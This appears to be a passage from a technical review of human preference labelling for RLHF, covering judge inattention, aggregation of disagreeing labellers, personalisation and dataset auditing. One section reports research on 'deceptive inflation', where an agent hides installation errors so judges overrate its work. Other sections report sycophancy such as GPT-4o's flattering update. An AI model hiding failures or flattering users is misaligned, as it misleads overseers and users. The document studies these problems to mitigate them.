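log-odds of choosing y over y′ = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is the true difference in reward that a judge would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β ≥ 0 sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default η is a pull towards one response for some other reason, such as its position on the screen or its formatting. The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort.

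Judges can split in the same proportion on two pairs of answers, either because the answers are close in quality or because most judges miss the difference. Suppose both answers in the first pair are sound and one is slightly clearer, so Δ is 0.2, and judges notice the difference easily, so β is 1. In the second pair, one answer contains a serious legal error, so Δ is 2, but few judges check the law, so β is 0.1. With no default, the log-odds are 0.2 for both pairs, and 55% of judges choose the better answer. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both pairs the same small gap, although a mistake about the second could do far more harm.

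A default can also reverse the majority. If the answer with the legal error sounds more authoritative, and the default adds 0.5 to its log-odds of being chosen, those log-odds become 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and 57% of judges choose it.

Even without a default, low attention makes labels much less informative. Suppose a developer knows that one response is better by δ but not which one. To keep the chance of choosing wrongly at or below α, Xing proves that any method needs at least

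n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / ( βδ · tanh(βδ/2) )

independent labels, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its argument when that is small. For a true difference of 1 and a 5% error rate, the numerator is 1.62. At an attention of 1, the denominator is 0.462, so the developer needs at least 4 labels. At an attention of 0.1, the denominator is 0.0050 and the minimum is 325. Taking a simple majority vote would require more than these minimums, about 11 labels in the first case and 1,100 in the second.

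At low attention, the number of labels needed falls with the square of β, so doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the minimum from 325 to 82. Giving judges more time would therefore be worthwhile if it doubled their attention and less than quadrupled the cost of a label. Some active selection methods choose pairs on which judges split evenly, but this is no substitute for greater attention, because an even split may mean that the judges noticed nothing, in which case another label adds almost no information.

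Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive. By the square rule, learning about a small difference from the least sensitive participant would take about 36 times as many choices as learning about it from the most sensitive. Eyesight and effort, as well as attention, may explain some of this variation. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same rise as for a full step in quality, though people may look longer at an option they already favour.

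### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Attention would only rescale the scores if it were the same for every pair and there were no defaults. When attention varies between pairs, a Bradley–Terry model can rank responses wrongly even if the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose a tenant asks about a deadline. Response A gives the right deadline and the full procedure, but deep in a long answer. Response B gives only the right deadline, in its first line, and response C gives a wrong one in its first line. Judges comparing B with C see the contradiction at once and check it, but judges comparing A with either of the others often stop reading before they reach what makes A better.

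| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Judges choosing the better response | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

If scores could fit these choices, the log-odds of A over C would be 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but they are only 0.4. When every pair occurs equally often, the best fit ranks responses by their overall share of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 64%, averaging 40% against A and 88% against C. The fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so B ranks first. More labels would make these scores more precise but would not put A first.

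A general preference model, which predicts each pair separately, would reproduce the three majorities and put A first. But it would also reproduce a majority that was wrong.

### What labels alone cannot separate

Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, so the log-odds are about 0.4. A might be slightly better, with a true difference of 0.4 that judges notice fully. It might be much better, with a true difference of 4 but an attention of only 0.1. Or A might be worse by 1, with an attention of 0.1 and a default of 0.5 in its favour. All three explanations predict the same labels.

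Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. For any rewards and any attention levels, setting each pair's default to the observed log-odds minus β · Δ gives a perfect fit. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any rewards that rank each pair as its majority does will still fit with suitable attention levels. We could not tell which explanation is right by using a larger model or collecting more labels of the same kind.

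A developer can isolate some defaults by experiment, such as a preference for whichever response appears first, by swapping the order. If the log-odds in favour of A are 0.5 when it appears first and −0.1 when it appears second, then appearing first adds 0.3, and A leads by 0.2 without the effect of position. Swapping the order doesn't isolate a default for confident prose, because the prose moves with the response. A consistent preference for familiar formats may not show up as a poor fit either, since it can add to the scores of responses that use them.

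Varying attention, by contrast, should usually leave cycles in the data. Xing looked for them in votes from LMArena, treating each language model as an item with a single score. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic share, which is the share of variation in the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce, was 4.2%. In 2,000 simulations of votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model, sampling noise alone produced an average share of 2.5% and rarely one as high as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

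The test is good evidence that single scores do not fit these votes exactly, but weak evidence that attention is the reason. The votes combine many prompts and people, which can create cycles by itself, and the platform chose which models to compare. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The excess was largest for coding prompts, as we might expect if limited attention were the cause, but absent for mathematical ones, which can also be hard to check. The misfit was also small, since using single scores lost about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, most of which was probably sampling noise.

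### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even a perfectly attentive judge can't assess what the interface doesn't show. This is a common problem with agents, which may run hundreds of commands before reporting a result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that judges respond to the reward they expect, given what they saw and what they believe about the rest.

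In their main example, an agent installs software and the judge reads a log. The agent can run a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −2 if the log shows the error and −3 if the agent hides it, while skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log shows nothing, a judge who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance of a skipped installation expects −0.6. The judge therefore prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, although it is worse. The judge would prefer the visible failure only if they thought the chance of a hidden one was more than two-thirds.

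Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation, because the policy earns a higher score by making the judge overestimate its work. A judge who is too suspicious causes a different problem, overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the judge suspects that the agent skipped it, the agent learns to produce long logs that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove a theorem for cases where the same events always look the same to the judge. In these cases, a policy that is best according to the labels but not in reality must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that the labels underrate. The theorem applies to DPO as well as RLHF.

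A developer can try to correct the labels by modelling what the judge believes. Lang and colleagues tested this in four toy cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. Even with the judge's beliefs known exactly, the correction found the best policy in only three cases, and judging by the theory, one of those was luck. The remaining problem is that the labels lack information. In the installation example, success looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so even unlimited labels reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by the judge's beliefs.

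When labels are wrong because judges saw only part of what happened, showing them more addresses the cause. Since full inspection is expensive, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements made with complete information and many made with less. They also suggest letting judges ask the policy about what they can't see, but that helps only if its answers are truthful.

### When approval stands in for judgement

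On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the clicks did by themselves.

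OpenAI's checks before launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and the user trial could not easily expose the problem because it measured much the same approval that the new reward signal encouraged. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after launch, and acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

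*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a bias like this gets from labels into a policy. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, it compares responses that agree with the belief to responses that correct it. If Bradley–Terry scores can represent the judges' choices, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the log-odds of judges preferring agreement, averaged across these pairs, are positive. The size of each majority therefore matters, as well as which side has it. If 55% of judges prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but 95% prefer the correction in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11 and the reward slightly favours correction.

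Optimisation then magnifies any difference in reward. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing responses all score 0.5 more than corrections. With τ at 0.25, the best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, and so agrees 65% of the time. A model that began by agreeing 1% of the time would reach only 7%.

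Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user over correcting them. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual prompts and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the best-scoring of several responses made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. The experiment used finished reward models, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from human labels.

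Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute how much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. However, preference-trained models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so preferences may still have contributed indirectly.

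Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that researchers studying sycophancy have been measuring two different behaviours. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, already defer to a claim in the prompt, and give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But they mostly keep their answer when the user says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Wherever Yao and colleagues could compare a further-trained model with its base model, the further-trained model gave way more often. This increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and added to it in OLMo 2.

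The response generators may explain part of this difference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3's DPO stage raised the share of correct answers the model abandoned under pressure from 12% to 32%, even though the preference pairs did not reward agreement. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Across 15 further training runs, the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy rate. Reversing the labels on pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B cut the rate from 35% to 0.6%. When GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a varied pool of models, the increase was less than half that from the full dataset.

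Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points for the same stage of Olmo 3, but they used different questions and kinds of pressure, and the starting rate was about 60%. Both groups found that Tülu 3's original DPO stage made the model slightly less likely to give way under pressure. Preference training can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the data. To learn a particular dataset's effect, a developer should measure sycophancy before and after training on it, because the labels may look fine even if the dataset increases sycophancy.

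### Experts, crowds, users and AI judges

Agreement between labellers is easy to measure, but it shows consistency rather than accuracy, because people who all miss the same error still agree. Agreement rates also depend on the task and the options. In *SocialArena* (2026), three labellers choosing among four options all agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% by chance. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

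That paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for a model trained on the labels, but the real ceiling may be higher. If, in each pair, 83% of experts would favour the same response, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always picked the favourite would match a random expert's label 83% of the time. The ceiling is 71.4% only if experts split evenly on some pairs and are unanimous on the rest.

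Experts should help mainly by noticing what others miss, but their expertise doesn't always change the label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had an expert relabel 120 items in a study of hate speech. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88% of the items, and on 96% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with each other. A crowd majority was a good substitute for an expert on most of these items, but judging a legal answer may require knowledge that no one in the crowd has.

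Users know what they were trying to achieve and can say whether an answer helped. But they may also hold a mistaken belief expressed in their prompt, which an independent judge is less likely to share. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that labels from the prompt's writer therefore produce more sycophantic rewards. Asking users again after they have acted on the advice would measure their considered judgement better than an immediate click does.

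AI judges are cheap and consistent. In *TaP* (2025), they agreed with one another on more than 90% of 300 sampled pairs, while people agreed on nearly 80%. But models often learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes. If the errors of ten judges have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their verdicts reduces error only as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones would. Repeated labelling would not remove Gemini 2.0 Pro's tendency, which Zhao and colleagues measured, to prefer direct answers to ones that backtrack.

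| Labeller | Best used for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Errors that take specialist knowledge to notice | Costs more, and experts still disagree about open-ended work |
| Crowd panel | Differences that most people can see | Shared blind spots survive the vote |
| User | Whether the answer met the person's own need | Rewards agreement and immediate approval |
| AI judge | Large numbers of routine comparisons | Repeats the same mistake across the dataset |

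A dataset can mix sources of labels and use each where it is strongest. For example, AI judges could label most of the pairs, and experts could check the pairs on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample. The random sample matters because the judges may all miss a hidden error and agree on the wrong label.

### Testing ways to improve judgement

More time, better tools, AI assistance and written reasons could all help judges notice hidden differences, but the case for each is different. Xing suggests future experiments on time, access to information and AI assistance. The formula shows how valuable greater attention would be, but not whether any of these measures would increase it. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took about 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Harder choices took longer, but this doesn't show that extra time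 made people more accurate.

Tools that reveal more of what happened have firmer theoretical support, because Lang and colleagues show that seeing only part of it can leave an ambiguity that full observation removes. A judge who can open the files an agent changed no longer has to guess what an empty log means, though the judge may not open them.

AI assistance could help a judge notice that the deadline is wrong, but it could also lead the judge to adopt the assistant's verdict by default, without checking it. Written reasons can show the developer whether the judge noticed the deadline, and having to give a reason may encourage closer reading. But people can write a plausible reason for a choice they made on other grounds, and writing takes time that could go towards more labels.

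A developer can test these remedies on pairs whose true difference is known. For example, the developer might take 200 sound answers, plant a realistic error in a copy of each, and randomly assign judges to work with or without a remedy. If the remedy raises how often judges choose the sound answer from 55% to 75%, the log-odds of that choice rise from 0.2 to 1.1. By Xing's bound, the minimum number of labels needed to identify the better answer with 5% error would then fall from 82 to 3.

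To test an AI assistant, the developer should also include pairs where it gives bad advice. If judges then choose the flawed answer more often than they would unaided, they are following the assistant instead of checking the responses. The planted errors should resemble errors that models actually make, and judges should not know how many there are, or they may check the test more carefully than their ordinary work.

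## Combining labels from people who disagree

Careful judges can choose different responses because they want different things. A tenant who hopes to stay in the flat may prefer a conciliatory letter to the landlord, while one who has already moved out may prefer a blunt one. If the dataset records both choices but not who made them, a reward model has to give each letter the same score for both tenants.

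*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the labeller's identity, the criterion they applied and any information they had that the model lacks. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Most customers gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

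### How a reward model counts votes

When all pairs are equally common, a standard reward model ranks responses by their average win rate against the others in the pool, as in Xing's example of three answers about a deadline. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this also holds when the labels depend on hidden context, and they identify the rule as Borda count, an old voting method. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that also covers unequal sampling. The scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss make each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the opponents it met, equal to its actual one. Against the same opponents, a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by their average win rates.

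Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair is compared equally often, the win rates are as follows.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The model ranks B first, with fitted scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. It predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A to B. If the developer removes C from the pool, A comes first, by 60 to 40. The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developer sampled, even when people's preferences stay the same. If A and B are equally common, B comes first whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses.

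C could pass that threshold simply because the model that generates responses can phrase it in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives a response less weight when it has close neighbours in the pool. The developer then has to decide what counts as close.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same sensitivity in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. The researchers estimated how much people valued each answer, then calculated Borda counts while varying how often each answer appeared in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. These figures depend on an assumed formula for how people choose, because the surveys did not ask people to compare answers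 in pairs.

Developers often collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice, which can also change the winner. In the example, A would then win both its contests and come first, even with C in the pool. Ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training losses that follow voting rules other than Borda, so that a developer can choose the rule deliberately.

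Borda count tends to favour responses that few people strongly dislike, which supporters call consensus and critics call blandness. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average value, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but Borda count ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons.

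Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to rank B last, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win. Paid labellers have little reason to do this, but people who want to influence a public model might do it.

The Borda result assumes that every response can have its own score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many responses share, which can cause worse failures. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better.

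### How much value a policy can lose

A developer might want the policy that gives users the most value on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every response. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because the information matters far more to some students than to others.

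In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the average value of the best possible policy divided by the average value of the policy the method learns, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average value that the best policy would give them.

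Their model assumes that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user. Users choose by their own Bradley–Terry formula, in which β sets how reliably they pick the response they value more. The number of comparisons is unlimited, and the analysis covers one prompt at a time, for which the policy can learn any mix of responses. The bounds depend on the quantity

c = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

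When β is 1, users pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 73% of comparisons, and c is 1.08. When β is 5, they do so in 99.3% of comparisons, and c is 2.53. More reliable choices make the bound worse because they reveal less about how strong a preference is, as with a single judge who never makes mistakes.

| Method | Worst-case distortion if the policy can move freely | Worst-case distortion if it must stay near the starting model |
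|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | Between roughly β and c² for large β | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit |
| Nash learning | c | c |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least c | At least c |

An example shows why no method can do better than c with one comparison per user. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible responses. For 20% of users, response A is worth 1 and every other response is worth 0. For the remaining 80%, A is worth 0 and every other response is worth 0.1. A then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with each of the others, and they each win half of their comparisons with one another. It is therefore impossible to tell from the labels which response is A, although its average value is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08.

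RLHF does worse when the policy has to stay near a starting model that rarely writes the responses most common in the data. Suppose nearly every comparison involves response C, but the policy can hardly ever produce C. RLHF then chooses between responses A and B mainly by how each did against C, and can pick the one worth far less to users. Nash learning avoids this because it compares only policies that stay close enough to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's loss can be when the compared responses come from the starting model itself, which is a common way to build a dataset.

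### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models to detect hidden context. These models give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response.

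The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, in which labellers chose the more helpful response in half the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. Mixing the halves hides which criterion the labeller used for each pair. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into answering harmful requests. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

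| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (fixed scores) | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, judged by its low scores | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row ranks responses by the first percentile of their scores instead of the average, which penalises a response that is good by one criterion and terrible by the other. The models' scores also reveal the mixture. In the normal version, the response explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for both together.

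The experiment compared rankings by reward models but did not train a policy against them, which might have revealed new weaknesses. Comparisons alone also cannot determine the scale of the spread, so Fang and colleagues later added anchor questions. Neither method shows which people or which criterion produced a wide distribution. If a developer knows that half the labels concern harmlessness, it is simpler to train two reward models and decide openly how to combine them.

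### What to record

The easiest addition to a dataset is a pseudonymous identifier that links each person's labels. Linked labels can show whether an even split reflects indifference or strong disagreement. If people answered the same question twice without remembering their first answer, indifferent people would repeat their choice half the time, while people who pick their favourite 90% of the time would do so 82% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of labels to estimate how much preferences vary, then correct DPO's loss for that variation. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences.

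Several labels for the same pair can recover more if the developer knows what type of person gave each one. Suppose two types of user are equally common. One prefers A to B by 3 and the other prefers B to A by 1, so the average gap is 1 in A's favour. The first type picks A 95% of the time and the second picks it 27% of the time. When the labels are pooled, A is picked 61% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of only 0.45. If one person of each type labels the pair, both pick A 25.6% of the time and both pick B 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is e², about 7.4, and half its logarithm is the correct average gap of 1.

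This calculation ignores every pair on which the two people disagree, which is 71% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy has to discard disagreements. They suggest instead training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using them to relabel the dataset. This uses all the labels but requires more training. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, training only on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

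The developer should also record the criterion used for each label, because a labeller's identifier does not help if the same person judged helpfulness in some comparisons and harmlessness in others. Short written reasons can reveal differences that the instructions did not anticipate, such as one labeller taking "helpful" to mean thorough and another taking it to mean brief.

### How PRISM and Community Alignment did it

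*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to the person who gave it. The researchers used Prolific, a site for finding study participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In a survey, participants described their background and values and wrote a short "constitution" for how an AI should behave. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on earlier scores. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and participants later rated their reasons for choosing it.

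Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same responses. Differences between their ratings may therefore come from the prompts rather than their tastes. All participants spoke English, and the sample skews towards White, Western and educated people.

The Community Alignment dataset fills part of this gap. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the best of four responses to each prompt. The researchers wrote some of the prompts, and the annotators wrote the others. In the first turn, a model wrote three responses meant to reflect different values, and the fourth was an ordinary response from Llama.

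| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels linked to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | None | For each conversation | For 44% of comparisons |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

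Varied responses matter as much as annotator identifiers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found that people within each country differed widely over secular versus traditional values, and over self-expression versus security. In English, 21 language models gave almost entirely secular and self-expressive responses, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. With ordinary sampling, a set of four responses included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

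### One model for everyone

The best evidence for a shared model comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second had DPO training on everyone's PRISM labels, and the third had a version of DPO that also learned a set of numbers for each participant. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

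| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with ordinary Llama (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for each participant | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled labels | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on varied human feedback, and individual training added only about 1.5 points. After longer conversations, the two trained models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first. A shared model can also adapt to users without knowing who they are, because people with different needs tend to ask different questions. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

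However, PRISM contains little data about each person, so the experiment may understate what individual training could do. The models trained for each participant also kept a significant advantage over ordinary Llama after the researchers adjusted for the models' longer answers, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

### Models for groups

Grouping people is a compromise, because a developer can pool many people's labels and still serve a minority differently. But groups overlap. A user might be a tenant, a student and a French speaker, and those groups might favour different answers. Training a separate model for every combination of 20 groups could require about a million models.

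*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids this with a single policy that takes a user's groups as input. The algorithm keeps a mix of responses for each group, combines the mixes for the groups a user belongs to, and updates those mixes after the user's comparison. With enough data, no fixed mix of responses beats the policy by much in comparisons within any group. Under Gölz and colleagues' assumptions, this keeps distortion at or below c in every group at once.

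The improvement can be much larger when group membership predicts tastes. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the policy can produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the bound stays at c. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population.

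Adding groups requires little extra data unless the groups are small. Reaching the same error for a group with 1% of users as for a group with 10% takes a dataset ten times as large. The method also assumes that the developer has listed the relevant groups in advance. The coffee drinkers chose from four fixed options, so the test does not show how well the method would work for a language model that writes new text.

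### Models for individuals

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that an average user may not resemble anyone. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a shared model will tend to drop the caveats. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone would get a model that is wrong for them on all three. Many of these differences are legitimate; for example, an expert and a beginner need different explanations of the same idea. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. Grouping people cannot capture all of this variation, because two people with the same background may want different things.

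The main obstacle is how little data each person provides. Even if all 19 comparisons from a typical PRISM participant concerned one trait, such as length, the participant's true rate of choosing longer answers would be uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way. With Community Alignment's 67 comparisons, the uncertainty would still be about 12 points, which is small enough to detect a strong preference but not a mild one. Real users also have preferences about many traits, so fewer comparisons would bear on each.

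Personalised reward models therefore also use information from other people. In PRISM-X, each person's numbers are a weighted mixture of patterns that the model learns from everyone, so a few labels only have to determine the weights. A new user starts with a generic profile. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few example preferences in its input, without further training.

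Reward models are still fairly weak at predicting individual preferences. *PEBS* (2026) cites a benchmark of per-user preferences on which the best reward models reached 75.9% accuracy. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from three small reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another, which is one reason to ask the user who will receive the answer to rate it.

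Simulated users are not yet a good substitute for real ones. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. The simulation ranked the four models in nearly the same order as people did overall. But when given a participant's conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 69% using the participant's own ratings.

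Personalisation can also reinforce a user's mistakes. Suppose one user in twenty holds a false belief about deposits and prefers answers that agree with it. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled labels would score a correction higher, because the other nineteen users outvote that one. A model fitted only to that user's choices would score the error higher, and each agreeable answer could strengthen the belief.

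Pooling labels helps correct a mistake only when most people reject it. In PRISM-X, the two trained models, one pooled and one individual, together scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Users gave about 2.3 more points out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy, after adjusting for length and other traits. Because the analysis combined the two models, it does not show whether individual training made the problem worse.

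Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, fix their values in place or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes personalising within limits, with safety rules that apply to everyone. A sensible version would use personal labels for tone, detail and format, and shared labels from well-informed judges for correctness. The boundary is hard to draw for religion or politics, where people disagree about which questions are matters of fact.

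If labels are linked to the people who gave them, a developer can test how much personalisation is worthwhile by holding back some of each person's comparisons and checking whether a shared, group or individual reward model predicts them best. The test should leave out questions with a known right answer, because a model could score better on those by predicting a person's mistakes.

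## Auditing, filtering and enlarging a dataset before training

Reading a few hundred records is a good way to start auditing a labelled dataset, but readers tend to notice the faults they already had in mind. A more systematic audit checks the pairs first, then the labels, then individual records. This order saves work because relabelling can't help if the paired responses don't differ in the respect that matters.

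### What the pairs can measure

Movva and colleagues developed a method that lists how paired responses differ, without anyone having to guess the differences first. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's represents how the two differ, but people can't interpret the result.

To make the differences readable, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each set of differences from a handful of features. It has 32 features for the whole dataset, and about four are active for any one pair. If a feature stands for emoji, a positive value means response A has more, a negative value means response B has more, and zero means the pair doesn't differ in this way. Allowing more features mostly produced near-duplicates.

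A language model then describes what distinguishes the responses in five pairs where a feature is strongly active. Another model tests this by marking which response in each of 300 other pairs better fits the description. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

The audit doesn't require labels, so a developer can run it on a trial batch and change how the responses are generated before paying judges. For example, a developer who wanted to know whether people prefer optimistic advice to criticism would find that the response pairs in Community Alignment differ in this way, while those in PRISM differ mainly in style and in whether the model answers at all.

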